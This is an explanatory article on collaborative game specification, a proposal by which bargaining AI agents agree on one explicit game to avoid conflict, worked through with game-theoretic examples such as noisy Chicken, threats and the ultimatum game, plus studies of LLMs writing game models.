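# Collaborative game specification: how bargaining AI systems could agree on a shared model of their situation

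## Why different models of the same situation can lead to conflict

Collaborative game specification (CGS) is a family of bargaining procedures for two AI agents that model their situation differently. The agents first agree on one explicit game, then solve it to reach a deal. Jesse Clifton proposed CGS in *Collaborative game specification* (2021), a working paper. Clifton is from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering from advanced AI.

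An agent's private model is the game it believes it is playing, and the common model is the single game that both agents agree to treat as theirs. The proposal aims to prevent bargaining failure, which is an outcome, such as a war, that leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have had. Explaining why capable bargainers would fail in this way requires some game theory.

### Games, equilibria and the cost of conflict

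In game theory, a game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or insist. The payoffs below are invented, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
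| Player 1 yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 insists | 4, 0 | −10, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This game has two, leaving aside strategies that randomise. If player 2 insists, player 1 does better to yield (0 rather than −10), and if player 2 yields, player 1 does better to insist (4 rather than 1). The same is true for player 2. In each equilibrium, one player insists and the other yields, but the definition doesn't specify which player does which, so if each expects the other to yield, both insist and they crash.

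Both players prefer almost any other outcome to the crash, which is typical of conflict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose. Each therefore expects 40 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40. According to Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, a key finding of the bargaining model of war is that some agreement is always better for all states than fighting, provided there is no incomplete information and no commitment problem. Gallop also shows that this finding holds only for two parties. With three, war can be an equilibrium even when both conditions hold.

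Clifton takes the two provisos from the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may fight because they hide private information about their strength or resolve, or because a rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

The argument that conflict is inefficient holds within a given model, but Clifton worries that real agents may use different models, or none. In the territory example, suppose each state puts its own chance of winning at 80%. Each then expects 70 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 70. A deal is no longer possible, though only the states' beliefs have changed. Clifton adds that several remedies for bargaining failure also seem to need a shared, explicit game. These include safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off.

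Game theorists usually model private information with a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, which encodes what only that player knows, such as its payoffs or its resolve. All players start with a common prior, a single probability distribution over everyone's types, and each conditions it on its own type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that prior and the other players' strategies. This analysis depends heavily on the common prior, and it is hard to see how two AI agents from different developers would come to have one.

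### Two selection problems

Clifton wrote about this gap in 2020. Principals are the developers or other parties on whose behalf AI agents act, and each chooses an agent to deploy. These choices form a game in which the strategies are agents and the payoffs are what those agents earn for their principals over time. Ideally, the agents would do well on some welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by total payoff, fairness or a mix of the two. They would also be in equilibrium, meaning no principal could gain by switching to a different agent, so the arrangement would need no outside enforcement.

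The equilibrium selection problem is that many arrangements fit this description. Suppose the Chicken game above repeats forever. By the folk theorems of game theory, any attainable pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome if each player gets at least what it can secure alone (0 for both in this table), because the players can threaten long punishments for any deviation. They could take turns yielding, which averages 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 could yield twice as often as player 2, so that both average about 1.33. Or player 2 could demand even more, on the grounds that a crash hurts player 1 twice as much. Each of these arrangements is defensible, and two agents that follow different ones may crash repeatedly.

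Testing an agent against copies of itself is therefore not enough. Two teams might each train a population of agents until it settles on behaviour the team considers fair, and agents from the two populations could still come into conflict when they meet. In a 2021 overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton reports some experimental support for this from Stastny and colleagues, who paired policies from separate training runs of LOLA, a learning algorithm in which each agent anticipates how its counterpart will learn. In Bach or Stravinsky, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the pairs often ended with payoffs that both players could have improved on. The pairs did not have this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome.

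In the prior selection problem, agents that start from different priors about each other's private information can end up in conflict even if they agree on what would be fair. A prior is what an agent believes before the evidence comes in. Coordinating on one can make sense because an agent with limited computing power, whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network, could reasonably have started from many different priors. Other agents' private information is also particularly hard to learn from observation.

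### A threat that goes wrong

In Clifton's example, an agent called the Threatener says it will do something terrible unless another agent, the Target, hands over some resources. The Target cannot tell whether the Threatener is able to commit to carrying out the threat. Both agents do worst if the threat is carried out.

The outcome depends on the Target's prior probability that the Threatener is the committed type, and on what the Threatener thinks that prior is. Let r be the Target's loss from giving in divided by its loss from a carried-out threat.

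The Target gives in if its prior multiplied by the loss from a carried-out threat exceeds the loss from giving in, that is, if its prior is above r. A Threatener that can commit runs the same calculation with the prior it attributes to the Target, and commits only if it expects the Target to give in. Such a Threatener therefore carries out its threat exactly when the prior it attributes to the Target is above r and the Target's actual prior is below r.

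For example, suppose the Target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so that r = 0.2. The Threatener thinks the Target's prior is 0.3, which would mean the Target expects to lose 3 (0.3 × 10) by refusing. Since that is more than 2, the Threatener expects the Target to give in and commits itself to the threat. But the Target's prior is really 0.1, so it expects to lose only 1 by refusing, and it refuses. Both agents have acted reasonably given their beliefs, but the Threatener is bound to follow through, and the Target loses 10 instead of the 2 it would have lost by giving in.

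If the two shared a prior, the threat would never be carried out. If both used 0.3, the Target would pay. If both used 0.1, the Threatener would foresee the refusal and never commit. The threat is carried out only if the Threatener's prior is above 0.2 and the Target's is below it. Not every mismatch is dangerous, because if the Threatener used 0.1 and the Target used 0.3, the Threatener would hold back from a threat that would have worked.

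The agents would still disagree about which common prior to use, though. At 0.3 the Target gives up 2, and at 0.1 it keeps its resources, so the Target would prefer a low prior and the Threatener a high one. If the agents reported their priors and averaged them, the Target would have reason to understate its own. Clifton suggested in 2020 that principals could instead agree beforehand on a standard for how well a prior fits the data both agents have seen, and have the agents adopt whichever prior fits best. This requires much less than designing the agents jointly, but it assumes that the agents disagree about probabilities within the same game and that the data are enough to distinguish the candidate priors, and either assumption may fail.

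### From different priors to different games

The first can fail because agents may disagree about more than probabilities. Clifton (2020) noted only in a footnote that agents might model their interaction as different games entirely, and cited *Hypergames* (1980) by the operational researcher Peter Bennett. Bennett coined the term in 1977, according to *Hypergame Theory*, a review of the field by Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015). A player in a hypergame may misjudge what the others want, miss actions open to them, or fail to notice that some player is involved.

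In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) formally define a hypergame as a set of players together with one perceived game for each player. Each perceived game consists of the players, the available actions and everyone's preferences as that player sees them. In their example, two agents play a version of rock-paper-scissors, but one does not know that Scissors exists. Paper looks unbeatable to that agent until the other plays Scissors. Hypergame theorists call this result strategic surprise. They liken the example to the "Fall of France" analysis that Bennett and a co-author published in 1979, a classic of the field.

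A common prior would not help the surprised player, because a player can shift probability only among the possibilities in its model, and this player's model doesn't include Scissors. The player may also wrongly conclude that its opponent is irrational. Kovach and colleagues point out that an opponent's move can look irrational when it is rational in the game the opponent perceives. An agent that makes this mistake is in a poor position to bargain.

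Trencsenyi and colleagues also sort hypergames by what the players know about the mismatch. In a first-level hypergame, no player suspects that the others see a different game, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. CGS can start only in the second case, because an agent unaware of the mismatch has no reason to propose resolving it.

### Why more data may not help

In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Clifton argued against relying on agents' observations of each other to remove the mismatch. A model is unidentifiable if rival models predict the same observations, so that no amount of data from that environment can distinguish them. Under weak identifiability, which is milder and more common, the finite data an agent actually has cannot distinguish them.

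In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a division of some money and a Responder accepts or rejects it. If the Responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah retold this example with a $10 pot in the Alignment Newsletter. Suppose that however many rounds you watch, the Responder rejects anything under $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may be committed to refusing unfair splits, either because it decided to in advance or because it dislikes them. Both explanations fit every round you have seen. Now suppose you make this Responder an offer in a single game with no future rounds. If it was building a reputation, it no longer has a reason to and should accept $1, but if it is committed, it will reject the $1 and you will both get nothing.

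Clifton also gives a numerical version, in which the Responder counts any offer below 40% of the pot as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer has an intrinsic cost F, and rejecting one brings an expected future benefit I. The Responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if it is larger than F + I, and past play can reveal only that sum. With the figures scaled to a $10 pot, the fairness model has F = $1.50 and I = $0.50, while the reputation model has F = $0.50 and I = $1.50. Both predict that the Responder will reject anything below $2 in ordinary play. In a one-off game, rejecting an offer brings no future benefit, so the Responder's minimum is $1.50 under the fairness model and $0.50 under the reputation model.

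A Proposer who is 90% sure of the reputation model expects about $8.55 from offering just over 50 cents (0.9 × $9.50), compared with a safe $8.50 from offering just over $1.50. It therefore makes the low offer, which the Responder refuses if the fairness model is true. If the Proposer thought the two models equally likely, it would expect only $4.75 from the low offer and would make the higher one.

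The margin in the bad case is five cents, and it disappears once the Proposer's confidence falls below about 89%. The failure therefore occurs only if the Proposer is both wrong and very confident, and Clifton admits to setting up the example to favor this result. Still, observing more play would not correct the Proposer's error, because the two models assign the same likelihood to any history of play. A Proposer that starts at 90% confidence is still at 90% after a million rounds.

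Data from a different environment could distinguish between models that fit the existing data equally well. Laboratory versions of the ultimatum game, for example, are anonymous to rule out reputation effects. High-stakes bargaining between powerful agents offers fewer chances for controlled trials, and Clifton gives two reasons to expect the right model to be harder to identify there. First, an agent has to model its counterpart's model of itself, and perhaps further levels, which increases the number of models that fit the data. Second, agents sometimes act to hide their private information, because a Responder that benefits from looking committed has reason to hide that it isn't. Averaging over all the models that fit the data would be safer, but may take more computation than a realistic agent has.

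### Is the problem just not knowing one's partner?

Shah accepted that the two selection problems are hard but doubted that priors and equilibria are the best way to describe them. In the April 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah preferred to say that your best action depends heavily on who your partner is, that you may not know your partner well, and that you can do arbitrarily badly if you are wrong. The threat example fits this description because the Threatener would not have committed if it had known that the Target's prior was 0.1.

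Clifton agreed, but replied that principals who design agents, unlike strangers, can coordinate in advance on the features that matter, so that their agents know who they are dealing with. Shah was not persuaded, and argued that principals who can coordinate that closely might as well deploy one agent instead of two, which would avoid the problem.

The AI researcher Michael Dennis sided with Clifton. He argued that having several agents may be inevitable, and that there are reasons to want them, because a single agent is a single point of failure and concentrates power in whoever controls it. Principals may also be able to agree on a few things but have far too little bandwidth to settle every situation their agents could meet. An agent can then know a good deal about its partner and still miscoordinate. Dennis thought that coordinating on priors beforehand and coping when that has failed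 are both necessary at times.

The middle ground seems the most likely case for rival developers, and a procedure for agreeing on a model would be useful there, though some readers may feel that this doesn't clearly favor either side.

Shah conceded one technical point to Dennis. Shah had first argued that two agents cannot both hold well-specified beliefs about each other, since each would then hold a belief about itself. Dennis answered that game theorists avoid this regress by giving every agent beliefs over the same set of possible worlds, which includes what the other agents remember. Agents who share this set can reason coherently about each other even if they disagree about the probabilities. Players in a hypergame do not share such a set, so two agents in their position would have to build one themselves before they could bargain over it.

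## How two agents agree on a common game

Clifton published the proposal alone, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, on 6 March 2021. LessWrong is a forum for AI safety and related subjects, and its mirror, GreaterWrong, does not list the paper among Clifton's posts. LessWrong readers learned of CGS from Clifton's overview of the Center's work on multi-agent systems, posted three days later, and from Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter.

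The overview credits CGS with two benefits. First, agents that have agreed on an explicit game can apply a formal solution concept to it, which is a rule that picks an outcome or a set of strategies from a fully specified game. Natural-language discussion alone doesn't give them a precise enough description to do this. Developers can easily state and agree on a standard such as "choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff", but two agents can follow it together only if they add up the same payoffs. Second, CGS can remove dangerous differences in perception, such as the mismatched priors in the threat example, because the agents can settle on one prior as part of the common model.

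Clifton calls collaborative game specification (CGS) a partial solution. Two agents can share a model of Chicken and still crash if each has already committed to the equilibrium in which the other yields. CGS doesn't undo such commitments, but the Center on Long-Term Risk overview argues that CGS gives developers a fairly clear target to coordinate on so that their agents avoid making them.

### What a CGS policy contains

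A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. Before CGS comes in, each agent has a private model and a default policy, which is how it acts on that model when there is no common one. The private model may be explicit, as in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. It may also be implicit in the behaviour of a neural network, in which case someone has to extract it first. To these Clifton adds four parts:

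- A reporting policy determines what the agent tells its counterpart about its private model. The report may be truthful or distorted. For realistic problems, Clifton has in mind reports that describe how the relevant part of the world would develop under each agreement the agents could make, perhaps with a prior over what each agent wants.
- A set of acceptable combination methods specifies how the agent is willing to merge two reports into one game. Averaging the payoffs is the simplest.
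- An acceptance rule tells the agent whether to go along with the combined game or refuse and fall back on its default policy.
- A set of acceptable solution concepts specifies how the agent is willing to solve the combined game. One candidate is the Nash equilibrium that scores highest on some welfare function.

In an encounter, the two agents exchange reports and each applies its acceptance rule. If both accept, they merge the reports, solve the resulting game and play their parts in the solution. If either doesn't, both ignore the reports and act on their private models.

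Under Clifton's formal definition, a policy belongs to the CGS family if there is at least one counterpart policy with which it has a nonzero chance of reaching a common game and playing a solution of it. Two policies can therefore both qualify and never succeed with each other. For example, if one developer's agent accepts only averaged payoffs and another's accepts only some other method, every encounter between them ends in default play. The same happens if their sets of solution concepts don't overlap. If the sets share several concepts, the agents still need a way to choose among the shared concepts, which is the equilibrium selection problem again at a higher level.

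### Lying and refusing

In Clifton's basic version, the reports are cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that nobody can verify. Since the combined game depends on both reports, an agent can shift the agreement in its favour by misdescribing what it believes. Clifton calls the size of the misdescription the agent's distortion.

The remedy is for each agent to refuse when the other's report differs too much from its own model. Both agents are estimating the same situation, so honest reports should usually be fairly close, and a wide gap is some evidence that someone is lying. An agent tempted to lie must then weigh a better deal against a higher risk of no deal. Clifton notes that game theorists had studied this way of encouraging honesty in other settings, and cites Robert Gibbons's 1988 paper on arbitration and James Morrow's 1994 paper on international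 cooperation.

But a wide gap between two models is only evidence of lying, not proof, because honest agents will sometimes arrive at very different models by chance. An agent can't tell these honest cases from lies, so if it made an exception for them, it would have no deterrent left. Some honest pairs therefore fail to reach a deal. Clifton concludes more generally that under the simple version of CGS, agents in equilibrium will fail to agree on a common model with some positive probability. Studying such protocols is worthwhile partly because it shows how far agents can overcome their differences.

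Verification would help, because an agent that could prove part of its model would not need its counterpart to trust it about that part. Clifton cites a 1994 paper by the economist Hyun Song Shin for a setting where agents can disclose parts of their private beliefs in a form others can check.

### Noisy Chicken

Clifton illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which each agent sees a slightly wrong copy of the payoffs. C stands for yielding and D for insisting, with agent 1's action listed first. So (D, C) means agent 1 insists and agent 2 yields, (C, D) is the reverse, and (D, D) is the crash that happens when both insist.

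The agents disagree about agent 1's payoff at (D, C), which agent i observes with a random error εᵢ. If the error is positive, (D, C) looks to that agent like the equilibrium with the higher total payoff, and if it is negative, (C, D) does. Clifton suggests thinking of the errors as coming from different ways of estimating a model, which can give different answers even from identical data. An agent with unlimited computing power would account for the possibility that its counterpart sees different payoffs. These agents lack the computing power to do this, but their designers can simulate many encounters in advance and give them a simple procedure for handling the errors.

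By default, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that it estimates has the higher total payoff. Clifton uses this rule as an illustration, and CGS doesn't depend on it. Under this rule, agent 1 insists if its error is positive, and agent 2 insists if its error is negative.

| | Agent 2's error is positive | Agent 2's error is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's error is positive | (D, C) | (D, D), the crash |
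| Agent 1's error is negative | (C, C) | (C, D) |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the agents crash a quarter of the time. In another quarter both yield, which is harmless, but each would have done better had it insisted.

Under CGS, agent i instead reports the disputed payoff with its error plus a distortion δᵢ. Agent 1 wants (D, C) to look good, so its distortion is positive or zero, and agent 2's is negative or zero. Let σ be the scale of the noise. The agents accept the combined game if and only if

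|ε₁ + δ₁ − ε₂ − δ₂| < 8σ,

that is, if their reports differ by less than 8σ. Since the formula compares one report with the other, both agents always reach the same verdict. If each compared the other's report with its own private observation, one might accept while the other refused. When they accept, they average the two reported payoff tables and play the equilibrium with the higher total in the result. There is only one such equilibrium (barring an exact tie), so they can't crash.

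With σ = 0.5, the value Clifton uses, the cutoff is 4. In an example encounter with invented errors, agent 1's error is 0.3 and agent 2's is −0.4. By default both would insist and crash. The reports below are relative to the true payoff.

| | Agent 1's report | Agent 2's report | Gap | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.05 | Agent 1 yields |
| Agent 1 adds 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Agent 2 yields |
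| Agent 1 adds 0.5, agent 2 subtracts 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1.7 | −0.05 | Agent 1 yields |

Agent 1 wins the encounter by lying if agent 2 is honest. If agent 2 lies by the same amount in the other direction, the lies cancel out and the agents get the same outcome as if both had been honest. The lies then only widen the gap between the two reports, which brings the agents closer to a refusal.

In Clifton's model, the principals decide how much their agents lie. Each principal picks a distortion of 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ for its agent, which makes 16 possible pairs, and receives the agent's average payoff. Clifton simulated 1,000 replicates and found exactly one equilibrium, a pair from which neither principal would want to move. A table in the paper compares the equilibrium payoffs with those of default play. Clifton describes the set-up as a massive idealisation, since real developers won't meet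 to choose agents that are in equilibrium with each other.

A short argument that is not in the paper shows why CGS should help both players in this game, whatever the exact payoffs are. Suppose that the distortions cancel and refusals are rare. The agents then play (D, C) half the time and (C, D) half the time, whereas under default play all four outcomes are equally likely. In any game of Chicken, insisting is the better reply to yielding, and yielding is the better reply to insisting. Each player's payoffs at (D, C) and (C, D) therefore sum to more than its payoffs at (C, C) and (D, D), so replacing the second pair of outcomes with more of the first raises both players' averages.

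### Does the refusal rule do any work in the example?

Clifton found the cutoff of 8σ by "fiddling around" and expects real training to search over cutoffs as well. The calculations in the rest of this section are not Clifton's. They assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Noise with fatter tails would produce more refusals.

Suppose both agents distort by the maximum, σ. Their lies add 2σ to the gap, so their errors have to contribute the remaining 6σ before either agent refuses. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 1.41σ, so 6σ is more than four standard deviations from the mean. A difference that large occurs roughly once in 100,000 encounters, so there is only about a 1% chance of seeing one in 1,000 replicates.

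The next table shows the effect of tightening the cutoff from 8σ to 2σ, first when both agents are honest and then when agent 1 alone exaggerates by σ. The last column uses invented payoffs: a player gets 4 for insisting alone, 0 for yielding alone, 1 if both yield and −10 in a crash.

| | (D, C) | (C, D) | Crash | Both yield | Agent 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default play | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −1.25 |
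| Cutoff 8σ, both honest | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Cutoff 8σ, agent 1 exaggerates | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 3.04 |
| Cutoff 2σ, both honest | 43% | 43% | 7% | 7% | 1.06 |
| Cutoff 2σ, agent 1 exaggerates | 59% | 21% | 18% | 2% | 0.57 |

At 8σ, exaggerating against an honest counterpart has almost no downside, and agent 1 gains about 1.04 from it. At 2σ, agent 1 still gets its preferred outcome more often by exaggerating, but the crashes more than double and it ends up worse off than if it had told the truth. With these payoffs, the tighter rule makes honesty the better choice against an honest counterpart. With a milder crash it might not, because a less harmful default outcome deters exaggeration less.

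However, at 2σ, about 16% of honest pairs refuse each other. These are the most badly mismatched pairs, and the rule returns them to their default policies. Nearly half of them then crash, compared with a quarter of all pairs under default play. They crash more often because two errors that are far apart usually have opposite signs, and agents whose errors have opposite signs either both insist or both yield.

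Two agents that both exaggerate by σ under the loose cutoff average 2.00 each, since their lies cancel, while two honest agents under the tight cutoff average only 1.06. In this example, tolerating the lies would be better than policing them. That is weak support for tolerating lies in practice, because the example assumes no lie is larger than σ.

 Without that limit, each agent would have reason to exaggerate further, until refusals became frequent enough to stop it.

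Noisy Chicken is also an easy case for combining models. Both agents know the same two players and four outcomes and disagree about a single number, so "average" and "too different" have obvious meanings. The rock-paper-scissors player who has never heard of Scissors disagrees with its opponent about which actions exist, so their tables have different sizes. Such tables have no natural average, and it is unclear how many units of σ apart they are. Clifton leaves the choice of combination methods open, and the example doesn't supply one for mismatches of this kind.

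## How developers would choose and train such agents, and what could go wrong

In noisy Chicken, each principal chose one number, its agent's distortion. In an appendix, Clifton generalises this to a Bayesian game between the principals. Each principal chooses a whole policy, and the agents may meet in any of a range of situations instead of one game of Chicken.

### The game between principals

The game has four steps:

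1. Each principal i picks a policy πᵢ from a set Πᵢ. The sets are small enough that the principals can evaluate every pair of policies.
2. Chance draws an environment G, the true situation the agents will face, from a distribution P.
3. Each agent receives a private observation Xᵢ, which chance draws from a distribution Q that depends on G. The agent builds its private model from this.
4. Each agent takes the action πᵢ(Xᵢ). Principal i then receives a payoff uᵢ, which depends on both actions and on G.

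The principals choose before chance moves, so each cares about its ex ante payoff, the average over everything chance might do:

uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = ∫ uᵢ(π₁(X₁), π₂(X₂); G) dQ(X₁ | G) dQ(X₂ | G) dP(G)

A principal's ex ante payoff is the payoff averaged first over the pairs of observations the agents might receive in each environment, and then over environments. Noisy Chicken has only one environment, so only the agents' errors vary, and agent 1's average payoffs in the earlier table are principal 1's ex ante payoffs.

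Two policies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for each principal i and its counterpart j,

uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, πⱼ) for every πᵢ′ in Πᵢ.

Here πᵢ′ is any other policy that principal i could have deployed, so neither principal gains on average by switching.

Clifton separates CGS policies from default policies, which ignore the possibility that the private model could have been different. Two CGS policies succeed when they take the actions that some solution concept selects in some game the agents can describe. Two default agents that play (D, C) by chance also meet this condition, so a full definition would have to include the exchange of reports.

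The principals want a pair of CGS policies that is an equilibrium, improves on every equilibrium in default policies, and specifies a game with high probability. The second requirement may be impossible to meet in Chicken if the default policies include "always insist" and "always yield". When principal 1 deploys "always insist" and principal 2 deploys "always yield", neither gains by switching, and principal 1 gets 4 every time (using the invented payoffs from the earlier table). Two honest CGS agents would average 2 each, which is fairer, but the total is still 4 and principal 1 is worse off. A principal whose rival already yields therefore has no reason to want CGS, even though it improves on the muddled default play in the toy example.

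However, a stubborn agent does badly against a CGS agent. If the CGS agent receives no report, it falls back on its default policy and insists half the time. An agent that always insists then crashes in half of its encounters, scoring −10 each time, and averages −3 overall.

### When the developers' assumptions differ

The appendix assumes that both principals train their agents on the same distribution of environments, that the agents face this same distribution after deployment, and that the principals know each other's utility functions. Clifton calls the second assumption extremely unrealistic.

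Noisy Chicken gives a sense of what a mismatch costs. Suppose the developers tune the tight cutoff of 2σ in a simulator where σ is 0.5, so their agents refuse whenever the reports differ by more than 1. If σ is really 1, honest agents refuse each other 48% of the time instead of 16%, and they crash 18% of the time instead of 7%. Default play crashes 25% of the time, so most of the benefit is gone. (These figures assume normally distributed errors, as before.)

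The prior selection problem returns when developers train their agents on different distributions. The prior in the principals' game is how often each combination of private models comes up in training, which depends on the training environments and on how the agents learn from them. One developer might train a Threatener on simulated Targets that nearly always give in, while another trains a Target on simulated Threateners that nearly always bluff. When the two agents meet, the threat goes wrong as it did in the earlier example.

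The principals also face the equilibrium selection problem again, because their own game will generally have many equilibria, and agents chosen under different equilibria may refuse to cooperate with each other. Principals who don't know each other's utility functions are in a worse position, since predicting a rival's policy requires some idea of what the rival wants.

Clifton acknowledges both problems and leaves open how much CGS would help if developers did not coordinate. The more modest aim, which a single developer can pursue alone, is to build CGS policies that do well on whatever criteria each principal already uses to evaluate agents in multi-agent settings. But a policy that scores well against the developer's own test agents may still fail against another developer's agent, as the separately trained LOLA agents did.

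### Training an agent to use CGS

A developer would add CGS policies to the set of policies it already planned to use, then run its planned learning method on the larger set. The space of possible bargaining strategies is huge, and adding CGS policies steers the search towards strategies that there is some reason to think are safer.

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy demonstrators. Here, the demonstrators would respond to certain bargaining situations by offering to use CGS and then working through it with their counterpart. Clifton expects developers would need many such demonstrations to make the system reliable. CGS could also help people who bargain using powerful AI tools.

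Human demonstrators would struggle to write down a realistic strategic situation as a game. They would also have to choose a report that leaves them better off, in expectation, than their default policy. To help with that choice, Clifton suggests testing candidate reporting policies in a high-quality simulator. Noisy Chicken is a small version of this, with four distortions for each agent. A realistic simulator would also need good copies of rival agents, whose developers would be adjusting their own reports in response.

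For the first problem, Clifton suggests extracting a model from a trained agent that has no explicit one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at goals with many steps. Suppose you want to know how often an action leads to a certain result. You give the agent a goal it can meet either by pressing button A and then getting the result at most 30 times in 100 tries of the action, or by pressing button B and then getting it more than 30 times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. You repeat this with other thresholds, and the threshold at which the agent switches buttons gives a good estimate of the frequency.

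If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the number of sub-goals in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.01 the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The extracted model may therefore leave out rare events entirely, and in high-stakes bargaining these can matter most.

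The theorem is also about the environment's true behaviour, whereas CGS needs the agent's own view of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's view if the agent pursues its goals competently according to its own model. Their proof covers only fully observed environments and agents that don't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, though the estimates are less accurate for agents that randomise. The procedure takes the agent's goal as given, so the game's payoffs would have to come from another source.

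### Language models that write games

Large language models (LLMs) offer a more direct way to write a model down. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) built a system that turns a written description into a game tree, including what each player knows at each move. They ran it five times on each of 18 games. With GPT-4o, now an old model, it produced a correct tree at least once for every game, and all five times for 11 of them. For Nuclear Crisis, it succeeded in two of the five runs.

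Clifton suggested that agents might report partially observable stochastic games, which specify the players, the possible states of the world, the available actions, how likely each joint action is to lead to each new state, and what each player observes. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs on this format in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Each LLM modelled nine games three times, and the researchers compared the resulting 135 models with reference versions they had written themselves.

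Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a strict check that the model ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average similarity score was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missing and invented structure. Claude Opus 5 passed the check every time but scored only 0.171, mainly because it added structure. In one game, it invented bid levels that the description ruled out, and its game model grew to 101 states.

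The main difficulty now is that two LLMs given the same description may write quite different models, even if both are valid. For 11 open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 included chance events in 10 of its models and GPT-5.6 Sol included them in one. Djaffal and colleagues also found that scores varied more between games than between LLMs, and concluded that many situations have several reasonable formalisations. Better LLMs may therefore still write different models of the same situation.

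This is a problem for the refusal rule in CGS, which treats a wide gap between reports as a sign of lying. If honest agents often differ this much, a strict rule would block most agreements and a lenient one would let large lies through. The test may overstate the problem, because the researchers switched off the LLMs' reasoning and the score penalises harmless differences in level of detail. Two agents could also start from a shared draft and argue about its parts, which should leave smaller gaps than writing separate models.

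*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) describes something close to a draft of a shared model. GPT-5.2 reads the negotiating parties' position papers, compiles one list of goals, and scores each party's attitude to each goal from strong support to strong opposition. This places all parties in the same game. But position papers are cheap talk, so a party that expected an LLM to read its paper this way would have reason to exaggerate.

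### Agreed games in which the players still fight

Even if two agents agree on a game and solve it correctly, the solution may include conflict. Both causes of war that Fearon identified in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), private information and the inability to commit, can still cause conflict in an agreed game.

The earlier example, in which a territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10, can also illustrate private information. Suppose state 2 is either weak, with a 50% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance, so it expects either 40 or 70 from war. State 2 knows which it is, but state 1 knows only that state 2 has a 20% chance of being strong. State 1 makes a single offer, and they fight if state 2 rejects it.

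| State 1's offer | If state 2 is weak | If state 2 is strong | State 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Accepts, state 1 keeps 60 | Fights, state 1 expects 10 | 50 |
| 70 | Accepts, state 1 keeps 30 | Accepts, state 1 keeps 30 | 30 |

State 1 does best by offering 40, and there is a war 20% of the time. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger offer makes war less likely but leaves state 1 with less. A strong state 2 can't avoid the war by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement to get 70.

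Here both states have the same correct model and the same prior, so CGS has no disagreement to resolve. A different solution concept wouldn't help either. To always prevent war, a deal would have to give state 2 at least 70 whatever its type. That would leave state 1 with at most 30, but it expects 34 from war (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). If a strong state 2 could prove its strength, it would get its 70 without a war.

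To illustrate the commitment problem, suppose the two states are evenly matched today, but state 2 will have an 80% chance of winning next year. State 2 would be willing to promise an equal split of the territory for good. But next year it can expect 70 from war, so it will demand at least that much, leaving state 1 with at most 30. State 1 expects 40 from fighting now, so it attacks. Fearon also considers whether states fight because some issues cannot be divided, but finds this explanation less compelling because states can usually add side payments or link the issue to others.

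Clifton adds that agents in equilibrium may carry out threats to signal their resolve, or misread what they observe and punish defections that never happened. But CGS would make matters worse only if the agents would have fought less without it. For example, state 1 might by default make generous offers out of caution, until it worked out from the explicit game that a low offer does better on average.

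### Games that are agreed but wrong

Two agents can also agree on a model that is wrong. In Clifton's example, agents underestimate how often their sensors will falsely report a nuclear launch. In their model, putting weapons on a sensitive trigger deters attack and almost never leads to a launch, so both agents do it. Suppose they estimate the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 100,000 per year when it is really 1 in 100. Over 30 years, they expect a 0.03% chance of at least one false alarm, but the real chance is 26%.

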